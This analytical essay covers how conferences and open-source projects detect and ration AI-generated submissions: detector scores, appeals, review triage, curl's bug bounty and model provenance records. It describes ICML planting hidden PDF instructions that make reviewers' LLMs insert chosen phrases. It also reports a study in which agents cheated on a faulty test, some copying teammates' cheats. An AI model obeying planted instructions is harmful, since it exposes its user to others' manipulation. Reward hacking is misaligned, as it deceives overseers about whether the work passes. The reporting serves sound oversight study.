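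The chairs checked the submissions with Pangram, which splits a paper into windows of 250 to 350 words. It flags a window if it estimates the probability of AI-generated text to be above 0.75, and the paper's score is the percentage of windows flagged. A score of 100% means that Pangram flagged every window, not that an AI wrote every word. In the first run, 28.2% of the submissions scored 100% and 42.7% scored at least 90%. A year earlier, 11.9% of the track's submissions had scored at least 90%. As a control, the chairs ran Pangram on 159 papers from FAccT 2022, a conference on fairness in computing held before ChatGPT was released. All of them scored below 50%.

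A large window can cause a whole passage to be flagged for a small amount of AI text. The chairs therefore repeated the analysis with windows of about 100 words, and the share of papers scoring at least 90% fell from 42.7% to 12.7%. The share scoring at least 50% fell much less, from 70.5% to 62.3%. But smaller windows give the detector less text to judge, so it can score AI-generated papers too low. The chairs had ChatGPT generate ten position papers to test this. All ten scored 100% with the original windows, but only seven reached 90% with 100-word windows, and none did with 50-word windows.

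The chairs then tested which kinds of AI use Pangram would flag. They took a 100-word passage from each of ten FAccT 2022 papers and had GPT-5.5 edit, rewrite, extend or replace it. Pangram flagged the clearly impermissible edits but none of the permissible ones. It never flagged a passage of which the AI had written 20% or less.

These were the decisions, based on scores with the smaller windows:

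| Score | Further evidence | Result | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | None required | Rejected | 77 |
| 80% or more | An author had submitted several single-author papers or had another paper rejected | Rejected | 79 |
| 50% or more | The authors denied using AI or declared nothing | Rejected | 22 |
| 80% to 90% | None | Asked for proof | 123 |

The chairs rejected 178 papers before review, normally without appeal, and gave the other 123 papers' authors until 15 June to show that they had complied.

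The post's figures are too inconsistent to combine freely. It gives the number of submissions as both 969 and 971, a minor difference. But if 12.7% of submissions scored at least 90%, that is about 123 papers, and the decisions list only 77. Some of the missing 46 may be in the second row, but the post doesn't explain the difference. The 123 papers whose authors had to provide proof are also 12.7% of submissions, so the two groups are easy to confuse, but these papers scored below 90%. Despite the discrepancy, the chairs still appear fairly cautious, since they acted against 31% of submissions when about twice as many had scored at least 50%.

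### Was the evidence good enough?

Ten samples are too few to establish that Pangram won't flag permitted editing. If it wrongly flagged a quarter of all lightly edited passages, it would still have about a 6% chance of flagging none in a test of ten. None of the 159 papers in the control group scored high, so the false-positive rate for unaided human papers is probably below 2%, and Pangram's own audits put it below 0.1%. But the control papers were from 2022 and nobody had used an LLM to edit them, so they don't show how often Pangram flags the editing that the rule allowed in 2026.

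Saha and colleagues found a 3% error rate for polished reviews, but each review fits roughly into one window, whereas a rejected paper had at least half of its windows flagged. If errors in different windows were independent, a polished paper would almost never score that high. The errors may be correlated, though, because an author's unusual style could mislead the detector throughout a paper. In the extreme case where Pangram errs on all of a paper's windows or none, 3% of polished papers would score 100%. Saha and colleagues have no evidence on how strongly the errors are correlated, and they warn against applying their figure to whole papers in either direction.

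The chairs were very probably right about most of the 301 flagged papers, unless permitted editing causes far more errors than the tests suggest. If 2% of compliant papers were wrongly flagged, about the highest rate consistent with the control group, at most about 14 of the 301 would have followed the rule. At Pangram's advertised error rate, fewer than one would have. That is little comfort to an author who was wrongly flagged, especially one of the 178 without a right of appeal.

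The second row of the table is the hardest to defend. Submitting several papers alone isn't a breach, yet an author who did so lost the chance to respond, while a co-author with the same score kept it. The chairs presumably thought that someone who submits many papers alone is more likely to have used AI. They may well be right, but this means judging the author by a group average, which an overseer can correct by letting the author respond. The rule in the third row has a better basis because it penalizes a missing or apparently false declaration. Authors with the same score who admitted to using AI kept their place in review, a rare case in which disclosure helped.

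The chairs also put the burden of proof on authors. They argued that careful and careless users of AI often produce indistinguishable papers, and that the research community shouldn't have to do the work of telling them apart. Authors who appealed had to supply a version history and identify three drafts: one from before the AI's edits, one from just after its most substantial edits, and the final paper. They also had to show that the AI had added no new substance and that people had checked its changes.

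This is sensible evidence to ask for, but the rule the chairs quote required only a declaration, not saved drafts. Authors who had written in a program without a version history couldn't go back and create one. The request makes even less sense for an author who used no AI and so has no draft from just after the AI's edits. The chairs said they would consider equivalent evidence, which would help if they were generous about what counted. A conference can avoid most of this unfairness by announcing the requirement before submissions open, which the chairs expect to become normal.

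The post came out before the deadline for appeals, so it doesn't report their outcomes. The number of successful appeals would be the most useful figure in the case, because each would reveal a wrongful flag that the detector's score alone had not ruled out. Failed or missing appeals would be harder to interpret, since some authors would have been guilty and others would have lacked the records or time to contest the flag.

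### Hidden phrases at ICML 2026

ICML caught reviewers who broke its ban on LLMs, using a method that almost never leads to a false accusation. It checked only reviewers who had agreed to the ban. According to *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026), the organisers made a list of 170,000 phrases, drew two at random for each paper, and hid an instruction in the PDF telling any LLM to use both phrases in its review.

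The conference found 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers who had broken the ban. A person inspected every case, in part to make sure that the reviewer hadn't just been commenting on the hidden instruction. The conference deleted the reviews and removed 51 reviewers from the pool because they had broken the ban in more than half of their reviews. It also rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions. These belonged to 398 of the reviewers, who were reviewing because the conference required it for their own submissions.

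This evidence is stronger than a classifier score because the organisers chose the phrases at random. The chance of drawing any particular pair is below one in ten billion, and an innocent reviewer would be flagged only by happening to use the pair assigned to that paper. Agarwal and colleagues put the chance of wrongly flagging even one review under the ban, across the whole conference, at 0.0001. A classifier with a false positive rate of 0.1% is ten times more likely than that to wrongly flag any single human-written review. The ICML calculation also doesn't depend on how the reviewer writes, so a formal style or limited English adds no risk.

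The method misses a great deal, however. It works when a reviewer gives the file to an LLM and copies the answer more or less unchanged, and even then the LLM may ignore the instruction. In the organisers' tests, most models followed it over 80% of the time. The organisers acknowledged that the method was easy to get around and that people knew about it for almost the whole review period. Kim and colleagues' later survey left out everyone the conference had caught, yet 22.5% of respondents under the ban admitted to using an LLM.

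A detected phrase proves that an LLM processed the paper, which was enough to break this rule. It doesn't prove that the review was bad, and the organisers said they were not judging its quality. The 497 rejections were punishment for a broken promise and had nothing to do with the merit or origin of the rejected papers. They also penalised co-authors who may have known nothing about the review, and being nearly certain of the breach doesn't settle whether that was fair to them.

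Hidden instructions can also lead reviewers to falsely accuse authors of planting them. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that NeurIPS used such instructions in 2026 to enforce its ban on uploading papers to chatbots. Sören Auer, a computer scientist, saw the text after converting a PDF and assumed that the authors had planted it to manipulate AI reviewers. He initially rejected their paper and withdrew his objection only when he found similar text in a second one. NeurIPS told reviewers who noticed the instructions not to hold them against the authors, but a reviewer who never asked about them might still have done so.

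Auer also objected that a trap which presumes bad faith damages the trust that reviewing depends on. Nihar Shah, who led the ICML effort, replied that researchers had given it "overwhelming support" because they were tired of reviewers pasting in AI reviews without any effort. Both may be right, since people who support using traps on others can still resent finding one in their own papers. The Transmitter reported that one of the NeurIPS phrases was "The claims of the paper", which any reviewer might write. Such a phrase is weak evidence by itself, and its strength depends on how the conference combined it with others.

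### Writers working in a second language

The belief that detectors are biased against non-native writers comes mainly from a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues. They ran seven detectors on 91 English-test essays by Chinese students and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the Chinese students' essays as AI-written, compared with 5.1% of the Americans'. About a fifth of the Chinese students' essays were flagged by all seven. This was apparently because people with a smaller vocabulary write more predictably, and predictable text looks like an LLM's. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) recounts that the detectors also flagged the American essays much more often after ChatGPT simplified their vocabulary.

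Newer tests don't support a general claim of this kind. In *Different Time, Different Language*, Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026) repeated the comparison in Czech with three types of detector, one of them commercial, and found no systematic bias against non-native writers. Non-native writers' essays were less predictable to a language model than those of native speakers. Learners' limited vocabulary makes their text more predictable, but their mistakes with Czech's complicated word endings have a larger effect in the opposite direction. The result may not carry over to English, but it shows that detectors don't always produce the gap found in 2023.

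*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) reports a much larger test on English academic writing. It ran 13 freely available detectors on 135,389 manuscripts by non-native writers, collected from a professional editing service, and on their edited versions. For manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, the detectors' false positive rates ranged from 0.0% to 100.0%, with four below 1% and six at 88% or more. Human editing left the content and authorship unchanged, but it cut one detector's false positive rate from 16.7% to 7.6% and raised another's from 19.9% to 27.3%.

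Park and colleagues had no native writers to compare with, so they measured sensitivity to style rather than bias. They also did not test commercial detectors. A detector can have a low false positive rate because it seldom flags anything. Binoculars, which had the 0.0% rate, detected only about 22% of the fully generated reviews in the harder part of Saha and colleagues' test.

An informal test offers some reassurance that Pangram rarely flags human writing as AI-generated. Whitcomb (2026), in *Pangram works, please stop committing fraud*, reports that the blogger Cremieux ran the test in response to a claim that detectors are biased against African writers. Pangram flagged none of 150 articles that the *Pan African Review* had published before 2024. If those articles were a random sample, Pangram's false positive rate on the *Review*'s articles from that period is probably below 2%. But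 Pangram's training data may have included some of the articles as examples of human writing, which would make the result look better than it should.

Under a rule that permits polishing, a detector can harm non-native writers more even if it treats unaided writers equally. Non-native writers have the most reason to use an LLM for language, and the detector's remaining errors are concentrated in polished text. Saha and colleagues found similar error rates for reviews that an LLM had translated. An overseer who permits language help should test the detector on work that received it.

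A detector's error rate depends on the kind of document as well as the writer. A simple detector that Al Ali and colleagues trained on Czech books and newspapers wrongly flagged 1% of similar human texts but 80% of thesis abstracts from 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT. A university that trusted the 1% figure and used the detector on those abstracts would have falsely accused most of the students who wrote them. Any institution with an archive can run the same test by giving a detector submissions it accepted before late 2022 and counting how many are flagged.

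### Triage, a request for evidence or rejection

How sure an overseer must be depends on what happens to a flagged submission. If a wrongful rejection does k times as much harm as letting a breach through, rejection is justified only when the probability of a breach is above k ÷ (1 + k). This threshold is 90% for k = 9 and 99% for k = 99. A flag meets both thresholds in the first row of the base-rate table and neither in the last row.

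Triage, which means using flags to decide what to look at first, requires much less certainty because a wrong flag leads only to some extra checking. Most commercial classifiers are good enough for this. However, the editor or programme chair should keep the flag from the reviewers, because it is also an AI label and may lower their ratings. Gusev, who ran MELD on about 500,000 reviews, warns that detectors can err across language backgrounds, fields and templates, and that their labels must not be used to justify action against an individual reviewer.

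The next step is to ask the submitter for evidence. 机器之心's *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026), a Chinese news article, describes how Shah tried this at the journal TMLR in August 2026. He picked ten papers that the journal was about to reject without review and invited their authors to discuss them first. One withdrew the paper, one was too busy and one failed to appear. He discussed the other seven papers with their authors, and in three cases they couldn't answer basic questions, such as what a symbol meant or where the paper supported a claim in its abstract. None of the ten papers went on to review.

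The experiment was small and informal, and Shah chose papers that already looked bad, so it can't show how often authors in general fail to understand their work. An interview also tests understanding, not AI use. A student might forget a symbol in a paper they wrote themselves, and a careful author could explain an AI-written paper well. But understanding is closer to what many overseers want to know, and an author who can't explain the central claim has a problem regardless of who wrote the text.

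An interview can greatly strengthen a weak flag because it adds a different kind of evidence. In the last row of the base-rate table, 18 flagged papers are in breach and 20 are innocent. If we assume that 60% of the guilty authors and 5% of the innocent ones fail an interview, about 11 guilty authors and 1 innocent one fail, and the probability of a breach among those who fail rises from 48% to about 92%. Running a second classifier on the same text would add much less, since an unusual style can mislead both classifiers. An interview lenient enough to pass nearly all the innocent authors also clears about 7 of the guilty ones.

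Rejecting a paper requires evidence at least this strong. ICML's hidden phrases qualify, as does an author's own admission. A watermark can qualify under a complete ban on AI if the passage is long and the detector's error rate is known, but not under a rule that allows heavy AI editing. A very high classifier score across a long paper can qualify when breaches are common and the overseer has tested the detector on permitted work. Even then, the author should have a chance to respond, because reading a few appeals is a small burden compared with the harm of rejecting a paper for something its author didn't do.

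An overseer has much less evidence of AI use in code than in prose. Researchers tested these classifiers on prose, and Anthropic's watermark hardly affects code outside the comments. Levin's kernel patch moved one lookup table and dropped one marker, which is too little text for any of these methods. The maintainer could have learned that an LLM wrote it only by asking Levin.

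## Rationing review time before the work is read

A merit rule works only if someone reads each submission closely enough to judge it. AI has reduced the effort of producing work far more than the effort of reviewing it. A person still takes about as long as before to review a pull request (a proposed change to a project's code), but according to GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*, developers merged about 25 million in January 2023 and more than 90 million a month by mid-2026.

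Those figures cover only accepted changes, many of them between colleagues, so they are weak evidence about the queue a volunteer faces. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) examines 294 open-source repositories with more than 2 million pull requests and issues. The number of pull requests rose in 2025, while the share that projects merged fell. The merge rate for one-time contributors was 18% below the researchers' estimate of what it would otherwise have been. The researchers compare the effect to a denial-of-service attack, which makes a website unavailable by flooding it with requests.

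When more work arrives than reviewers can read, they can't use merit to decide what to leave out, because nobody knows the merit of unread work. Reviewing submissions in order of arrival isn't neutral, because it gives the most review time to whoever submits the most.

### Pull requests that maintainers call slop

Maintainers use the word "slop" for low-quality AI output that wastes other people's time. Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, searched 10,000 popular GitHub repositories for pull requests whose titles or labels contained this word or similar ones. After removing false matches, they were left with 1,786 from July 2024 to July 2026. The monthly count was at most 5 before September 2025. It reached 62 in January 2026, peaked at 342 in May and stayed above 320 in June and July.

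Only 76 of the 10,000 repositories had any work closed as slop, and two of them, the AI library Transformers and the programming tool Click, accounted for about 42% of the cases. Half of the 76 had four or fewer. The true numbers are higher, since many maintainers close bad work without calling it slop. Some of the growth may also reflect wider use of the word.

The flagged changes were mostly small, with a median of 37 lines in two files. Projects merged 11 of them and usually closed the rest within hours. That merge rate can't be applied to AI-assisted work in general, because maintainers had singled out these pull requests as bad. Authors disclosed AI use at the outset in 13.9% of cases, and in another 1.6% after a maintainer asked.

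Raskin and colleagues write that maintainers gave no reason for flagging or closing most of the pull requests. Their own count of unexplained cases is 439, which is the largest category but only about a quarter of the total, and 339 of those came from Transformers and Click. These were the most common entries, along with build failures (a pull request could have several reasons):

| Maintainer's reason | Pull requests |
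|---|---|
| None given | 439 |
| Broke the project's AI policy | 141 |
| Made no sense to the maintainer | 122 |
| Looked AI-generated | 117 |
| Pointless change | 92 |
| Broke other contribution guidelines | 88 |
| Author's profile | 82 |
| Duplicated an open pull request | 76 |
| Too little evidence of testing | 67 |
| Didn't fix the problem | 64 |
| Failed to build | 42 |

Software can detect a failed build before anyone spends time on it, and it can help find duplicates and missing tests. Deciding that a change is pointless takes someone who knows the project. "Looked AI-generated" is the weakest reason in the table because it doesn't establish whether the code works. Still, a maintainer who has closed hundreds of bad pull requests may be reacting to signs of carelessness and calling them signs of AI. Only 4.1% of authors protested, which suggests that maintainers weren't often badly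 wrong, although a careful contributor might leave without protesting.

The researchers think the unexplained closures may come from fatigue or a policy of not engaging. Either way, closing without an explanation saves the maintainer a few minutes but leaves a well-meaning contributor with no idea what to do differently.

### What reviewers want before they start

The 239 software practitioners surveyed in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* gave less weight to passing automated tests when a change came from an AI, but they did not treat AI authorship in itself as grounds for rejection. Each respondent said how likely they were to accept each of eight kinds of change without further explanation if it had passed the tests, first with a human author and then with an AI.

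| Kind of change | Likely to accept, human | Likely to accept, AI |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% |
| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% |
| Added tests | 79.5% | 61.5% |
| Restructuring that should not alter behaviour | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Performance | 23.0% | 12.1% |
| Concurrency (tasks that run at the same time) | 12.1% | 11.3% |
| Complex new features | 11.7% | 7.5% |
| Security-sensitive code | 8.4% | 5.4% |

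The largest gap is for restructured code. Tests can miss a change in behaviour, so reviewers rely on the author to know what the old code was for. The measured gaps are probably larger than the real ones, because the AI question always came second and asked specifically about further *human* explanation.

The same respondents also said they wanted more evidence for AI changes. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), 43.9% said they would block an AI change if they still had doubts at the end of a review, compared with 19.4% for a human change. If they act on this, AI widens the gap between the effort of producing work and the effort of reviewing it, because production gets easier and review gets slower. But people's answers may not match their behaviour. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to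 accept a revision labelled as human or AI work. The label had no statistically supported effect, while more complex code led them to accept more wrong revisions.

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* reports that reviewers want a rationale, validation and an owner. The rationale explains why this project needs the change. Validation is evidence that the change works, such as a test that failed before and passes now, or a measurement of the promised speed-up. The owner is someone who understands the code and will fix it later. If any of these is missing, the reviewer has to supply it, and the paper calls this leftover work "reviewability debt". One respondent complained about contributions where AI "saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour".

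Respondents' reasons for postponing or skipping an AI change fit this account. The most common was a vague or generic AI-written description (64.9%), followed by missing tests for changed behaviour and very large changes that the author hadn't split up (51.0% each). Only 13.4% said they now review AI changes last.

An LLM can write a fluent rationale for a change that its sender doesn't understand. Perhaps for this reason, respondents judging newcomers' AI work gave most weight to how the person behaved during the review. A professional response to feedback was highly influential for 82.4% of them, compared with 23.4% for an active GitHub profile. But reviewers can't use that response to decide what to read first, because they see it only after they have spent time writing feedback. Evidence of testing, which 81.2% rated as highly influential, can arrive with the submission. A project can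 also ask the contributor one short question before anyone starts reading. More than half of respondents (55.6%) would first ask newcomers suspected of sending careless AI work to show that they understand it.

None of these requirements depends on a change's origin, so a project could apply them to everyone. But only 19.2% of respondents said they use the same entry criteria regardless of who wrote the change.

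### A queue with time for half the work

Whether a project should sort its review queue by origin depends on how well it can sort by other means. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project receives 40 submissions and has 10 hours for review, enough for 20 full reviews of 30 minutes each. Of the 25 marked as AI work, 5 (20%) are good enough to merge, and of the other 15, 9 (60%) are. Suppose also that the verdict of a full review is always correct.

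If reviewers choose submissions at random, they merge 7 on average, because 14 of the 40 submissions (35%) are good. If they read the unmarked submissions first, they merge all 9 good ones, then find one good AI submission on average in their remaining five reviews, for a total of 10.

They could instead spend three minutes on each submission without knowing its origin, checking whether it builds, explains its purpose and comes with evidence of testing. This takes two hours and leaves time for 16 full reviews. If the check removes 80% of the 26 bad submissions and wrongly removes 5% of the 14 good ones, 5.2 bad and 13.3 good submissions remain on average:

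16 × 13.3 ÷ (13.3 + 5.2) ≈ 11.5 merges

If it removes only 40% of the bad ones, 15.6 of them remain:

16 × 13.3 ÷ (13.3 + 15.6) ≈ 7.4 merges

| How the project chooses what to read | Full reviews | Merges |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 20 | 7 |
| Unmarked work first | 20 | 10 |
| Check that removes 80% of bad work | 16 | 11.5 |
| The same check, then unmarked work first | 16 | 11.9 |
| Check that removes 40% of bad work | 16 | 7.4 |
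| The same check, then unmarked work first | 16 | 9.6 |

The good check beats sorting by origin, and once a project has it, also sorting by origin adds only 0.4 merges. The poor check is hardly better than choosing at random. Adding it to a queue already sorted by origin slightly reduces merges, from 10 to 9.6, because the check takes as much time as four full reviews. A three-minute check has to remove about 69% of the bad work to match sorting by origin.

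The check also has to be quick. If it removes 80% of bad work but takes six minutes, reviewers have time for only 12 full reviews and the project merges about 8.6 submissions. If software does the same job without using reviewers' time, they can read everything that passes and merge all 13.3 remaining good submissions. Better automated checks may therefore help a project with a crowded queue more than any rule about AI.

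Sorting by origin is also hard on people who used AI well. A good AI submission has a 20% chance of getting a review, while every unmarked submission gets one. With the good check, a good submission has about an 82% chance of a merge, whatever its origin. If 40 new submissions arrive every week, the 20 AI submissions left over are never reviewed, so giving AI submissions a lower priority in practice bans four fifths of them.

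The gain from sorting also shrinks when submitters conceal their AI use. Submitters initially disclosed it in about 14% of the flagged pull requests. If AI submissions were marked at that rate, reading unmarked work first would yield 7.3 merges, barely more than reading at random. This estimate may be pessimistic, because careful contributors may disclose more often than the people behind those pull requests.

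The 20% figure for AI work can also go out of date. A project that sorts by origin should therefore randomly choose which five AI submissions it reads, so that their results show whether the figure still holds. It can test a quick check by fully reviewing a few submissions the check rejected.

### Security reports at curl

The curl project can automatically filter proposed code changes but not security reports. curl is a program and library for transferring data over the internet, with perhaps thirty billion installations. A code change has to pass about 200 automated jobs before anyone spends time on it, and in January 2026 Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, wrote that AI-generated pull requests had not been a problem for the project. Vulnerability reports go through no such tests, so someone has to read the code and work out whether each claim is true.

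From April 2019 the project ran a bug bounty that paid people for reporting real vulnerabilities. In the first five and a half years it received 477 reports and confirmed 15.4% of them. Most bad reports took only minutes to dismiss, but Stenberg observed that "the better crap we get, the worse the problem gets", because a wrong report takes much longer to disprove when it is long and well written.

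AI then made reports of that kind easy to produce. By July 2025, about a fifth of the year's submissions were AI slop, and only about 5% of all submissions had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities. Each report took three or four people between half an hour and three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours in total. If every report took that long, the team would have spent 10 to 80 hours on reports for each real vulnerability when 15% of reports were genuine, and 30 to 240 hours when 5% were. Some of the team's seven members had about three hours a week for curl.

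The curl bug bounty stopped on 31 January 2026. Stenberg (2026), in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, called this an attempt to reduce "terror reporting". He wanted to remove the incentive to submit invented flaws, and blamed careless and bad-faith human reporters as well as AI. He had considered charging a fee per report but decided against it, because international payments are a burden and a fee would also deter people who had found real flaws.

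The problem changed within months. In April, Stenberg (2026) reported in *High-Quality Chaos* that slop was no longer a problem and that the share of confirmed vulnerabilities was back to 15–16%. Almost every report now used AI. It is hard to say how much the end of the bounty contributed. Developers from more than two dozen other projects told him they were seeing the same trend, so better AI tools probably account for much of the improvement.

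A rule against AI-assisted reports would have saved the curl team a lot of wasted work in 2025, but a year later it would have excluded nearly every real vulnerability reported. Stenberg rejects the advice to ignore such reports because a real flaw endangers curl's users however someone found it. Reading reports not marked as AI-assisted first wouldn't have helped either, since hardly any were written without AI.

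The workload did not fall when the reports improved. By late May the project received more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, and Stenberg spent almost all his working days on them. At the 2025 estimate of 1.5 to 12 hours each, seven reports a week would take about 10 to 84 hours. A merit rule can therefore overwhelm reviewers even when much of the work deserves their attention.

The maintainers responded by closing the queue for all of July 2026. Stenberg called the pause possibly their best decision in a long while. They returned to neglected pull requests, and no paying customer complained. He did not yet know whether attackers had benefited. From 26 October the project asked people to report low- or medium-severity flaws in its public issue tracker, so that others could help assess and fix them. Stenberg acknowledged that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit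 these flaws, and he kept the private channel for serious ones.

A correct bug report may still not merit limited review time if the problem hardly matters. In November a scanning service run by Anthropic sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once, at the project's own request. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports that the team confirmed 5 as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three weren't bugs, and one had the problem backwards, so its suggested fix would have created the flaw it warned about. About 91% of the reports identified something real, but users had seldom run into any of these problems, and Stenberg was wondering whether to stay in the programme.

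Stenberg's advice to people who report flaws is close to what the survey respondents wanted. He writes that the team rarely cares how someone found a problem, but the report should open with a short explanation written by a human and include a reproducer (a script that triggers the flaw) and ideally a patch. AI can now produce a reproducer from a prompt or two, so including one no longer shows that the sender worked hard, but the team can still run it to check whether the claim is true.

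### Limits on who can submit

Projects can also ration review by sender. In February 2026, GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* (2026) described new settings that let a project accept pull requests only from its collaborators, or accept none. In June, GitHub's *Limit open pull requests for users without write access* (2026) announced a milder option that lets maintainers cap how many pull requests an outsider can have open at once, and exempt people they trust. An AI agent's pull requests count towards its user's limit, but drafts don't. In August, GitHub's *Set pull request limits at the organization level* (2026) announced that organisations could set the cap for all their projects at once.

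Reviewers can apply the cap without knowing whether AI helped write a change. It makes contributors choose which of their changes most deserves a review, which takes none of the reviewers' time. Enthusiastic users of Homebrew, a tool for installing software, were each sending many similar changes. Homebrew's Mike McQuaid told GitHub that the cap reduced pull requests to a number the project could handle.

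A cap on each person's open pull requests does much less when the bad ones come from many people. The flagged pull requests that Raskin and colleagues collected came from 1,074 authors, and the typical author had opened one of them. These people may have had other open pull requests that nobody flagged, but a limit of two or three would probably have stopped few of these people. A cap within one project also doesn't stop someone from sending a single bad change to each of a hundred projects. GitHub says it is exploring ways to close this gap.

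Stricter filters admit only people the project has reason to trust. With Vouch, a system by the developer Mitchell Hashimoto, newcomers can't take part until a trusted maintainer vouches for them. GitHub plans to let contributors bypass limits automatically based on an earlier merged pull request, account age or organisation membership. Such filters take little effort to run, and they don't penalise a known contributor for using AI. They would also have let Levin's kernel patch through, because they depend on the sender's past work and not on the submission.

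Filtering contributors by their track record burdens newcomers most, as GitHub acknowledges. A first-time contributor has no merged pull request to show, and a beginner may also have a new account. According to Stenberg's figures, 29 of the 43 authors in curl's 8.22.0 release were new, and a filter that admitted only established contributors would have excluded all 29.

Shutting out casual contributors may not noticeably harm a project for years. An earlier study described in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* found that they made up 49% of contributors to popular GitHub projects but made only 1.7% of the commits, or recorded changes. Losing them would hardly slow development at first, but it would hurt the project later, when the current maintainers leave and nobody has been learning the project.

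A project can save review time without shutting out newcomers. In the survey, 38.1% of respondents would ask newcomers suspected of careless AI work to discuss an issue before sending code for it, and only 12.6% would close apparently unedited AI output outright. A project could also reserve a few full reviews each week for first-time contributors whose work passes the quick check. GitHub's cap on open pull requests is easier on newcomers than a vouching system, because even a limit of one lets a stranger submit good work.

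## Reviewing work where AI produces most of it

As of May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Anthropic thinks the 80% figure is probably too low, because its records miss some of Claude's code and the code not credited to Claude includes automatically generated lines that no person typed. In spring 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also put AI's share of his company's code at about 80% and said it was hard to know what AI was not writing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company’s code* (2026).

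In a codebase like this, knowing whether AI wrote a change no longer helps reviewers decide what to check. A rule to scrutinize AI-written code would apply to at least four in every five lines, and reviewers have little time to spare. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and the company says human review has become a bottleneck. Many of its employees also think Claude's code is now about as good as human code. If they are right, knowing that AI wrote a change reveals little about its quality.

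Two changes labeled "AI" can have very different origins. They may come from different models, follow different instructions or build on different earlier work, and someone may have checked one carefully and the other not at all.

### What to record

| Fact | Why an overseer needs it |
|---|---|
| Model and version | Different models make different mistakes |
| Instructions and data | A fault in either can affect everything made from it |
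| Other agents' work that the agent read | Agents copy each other's methods, including bad ones |
| Who or what checked the result, and what they found | A check by a related AI may miss the same faults |

A single sentence in an AI agent's instructions can affect how likely it is to cheat. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong and could be passed only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. When the instructions also said that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 in a group without that sentence. A reviewer could have rejected the 30 cheats by reading the code, but would have needed the instructions to find out why there were so many.

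The version matters because a company's name is a poor guide to how its models behave. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments, while several OpenAI models often did. But Vaid notes another study in which an earlier version, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats from its teammates far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did.

Records like these are easy to lose. For *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), a study of AI code review, a single model wrote 30 pieces of code, but only the run logs identify it as Claude Opus 4.6. Fourteen review sessions also crashed, timed out or returned unreadable output, and the researchers first counted them as reviews that found no faults. They caught the mistake and excluded the sessions, but the same mistake in a company's records would make unchecked code look as if it had passed review.

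An organisation that runs its own agents can have its software automatically record their part in the work. This avoids most of the problems with disclosure and detection, since nobody has to report AI use or guess it from the wording. An open-source project that receives work from strangers still depends on what they choose to report.

### Recalling a faulty model's work

The main benefit of recording which model did the work may come months after the overseer accepts it. Suppose a company merged 2,000 changes last quarter, and version B of a model wrote 300 of them. An engineer now discovers that code from version B sometimes fails to check whether a user's login has expired. Six of its merged changes have this fault, and no other model produces it.

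Re-examining all 2,000 changes at 15 minutes each would take 500 hours. If the company has recorded which model wrote each change, it can re-examine just the 300 written by version B, which would take 75 hours. It can also switch off the affected features in the meantime.

Judging each change separately can't do this. A reviewer judged all six faulty changes on their merits and passed them, and another such review might well pass them again. The new evidence came from different work and is relevant to these six only because they share its origin. Someone who knows how common the fault is, but not which model wrote a given change, should estimate a 0.3% chance (6 in 2,000) that the change has the fault. The chance is 2% for a change by version B and zero for any other.

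A record is less valuable when the fault is easy to search for. If the missing check always looks the same, a text search of the whole codebase will find it no matter who wrote the code. The record matters most when a fault can take many forms, or when the company has learned that something went wrong in a model's training but doesn't yet know what to look for.

The same reasoning applies to Levin's kernel patch. One dropped marker was minor, but if the LLM tended to drop markers, maintainers would want to check its other patches. They could find these only if each patch listed the model used.

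### Who reviews AI-written pull requests

Checks need to be recorded because much AI-written code has no visible review. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars (users' bookmarks). About 61% had no recorded review. Of the rest, 59% had comments only from AI agents, so people visibly helped review just 16% of the total.

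These figures seem to show that people neglect AI work in particular, but the comparison with human work in the same projects points elsewhere:

| Pull requests | Number | Any recorded review | Some human participation | AI-only share of reviews | Human-only share of reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By AI, all projects | 33,596 | 38.6% | 15.9% | 58.8% | 10.1% |
| By AI, projects with both kinds | 9,616 | 71.1% | 30.1% | 57.6% | 8.1% |
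| By people, projects with both kinds | 5,574 | 65.5% | 30.8% | 52.9% | 25.2% |

In projects that receive pull requests from both agents and humans, people take part in reviewing each kind about equally often. The low figure in the first row is therefore probably due more to which projects use agents than to reviewers' attitudes to AI. More than half of the reviewed human pull requests, too, had comments only from AI.

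Reviewers' behavior differs more. In the projects with both AI and human pull requests, 26% of human comments on the AI pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix a failed test, compared with under 2% on the human ones. A project that counts every human comment as oversight will therefore overestimate how much of its AI code people have assessed. Even the comments that Duma and colleagues classify as human review include "thanks" and "lgtm" (looks good to me).

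The data can also make review look rarer than it is, because a maintainer may read a change and approve it without commenting. The researchers did not measure the quality of the reviews or adjust for the size and difficulty of the changes. Agarwal and colleagues found that unreviewed merges of agent-written code became much rarer by early 2026, which is another reason not to treat 61% as the current rate.

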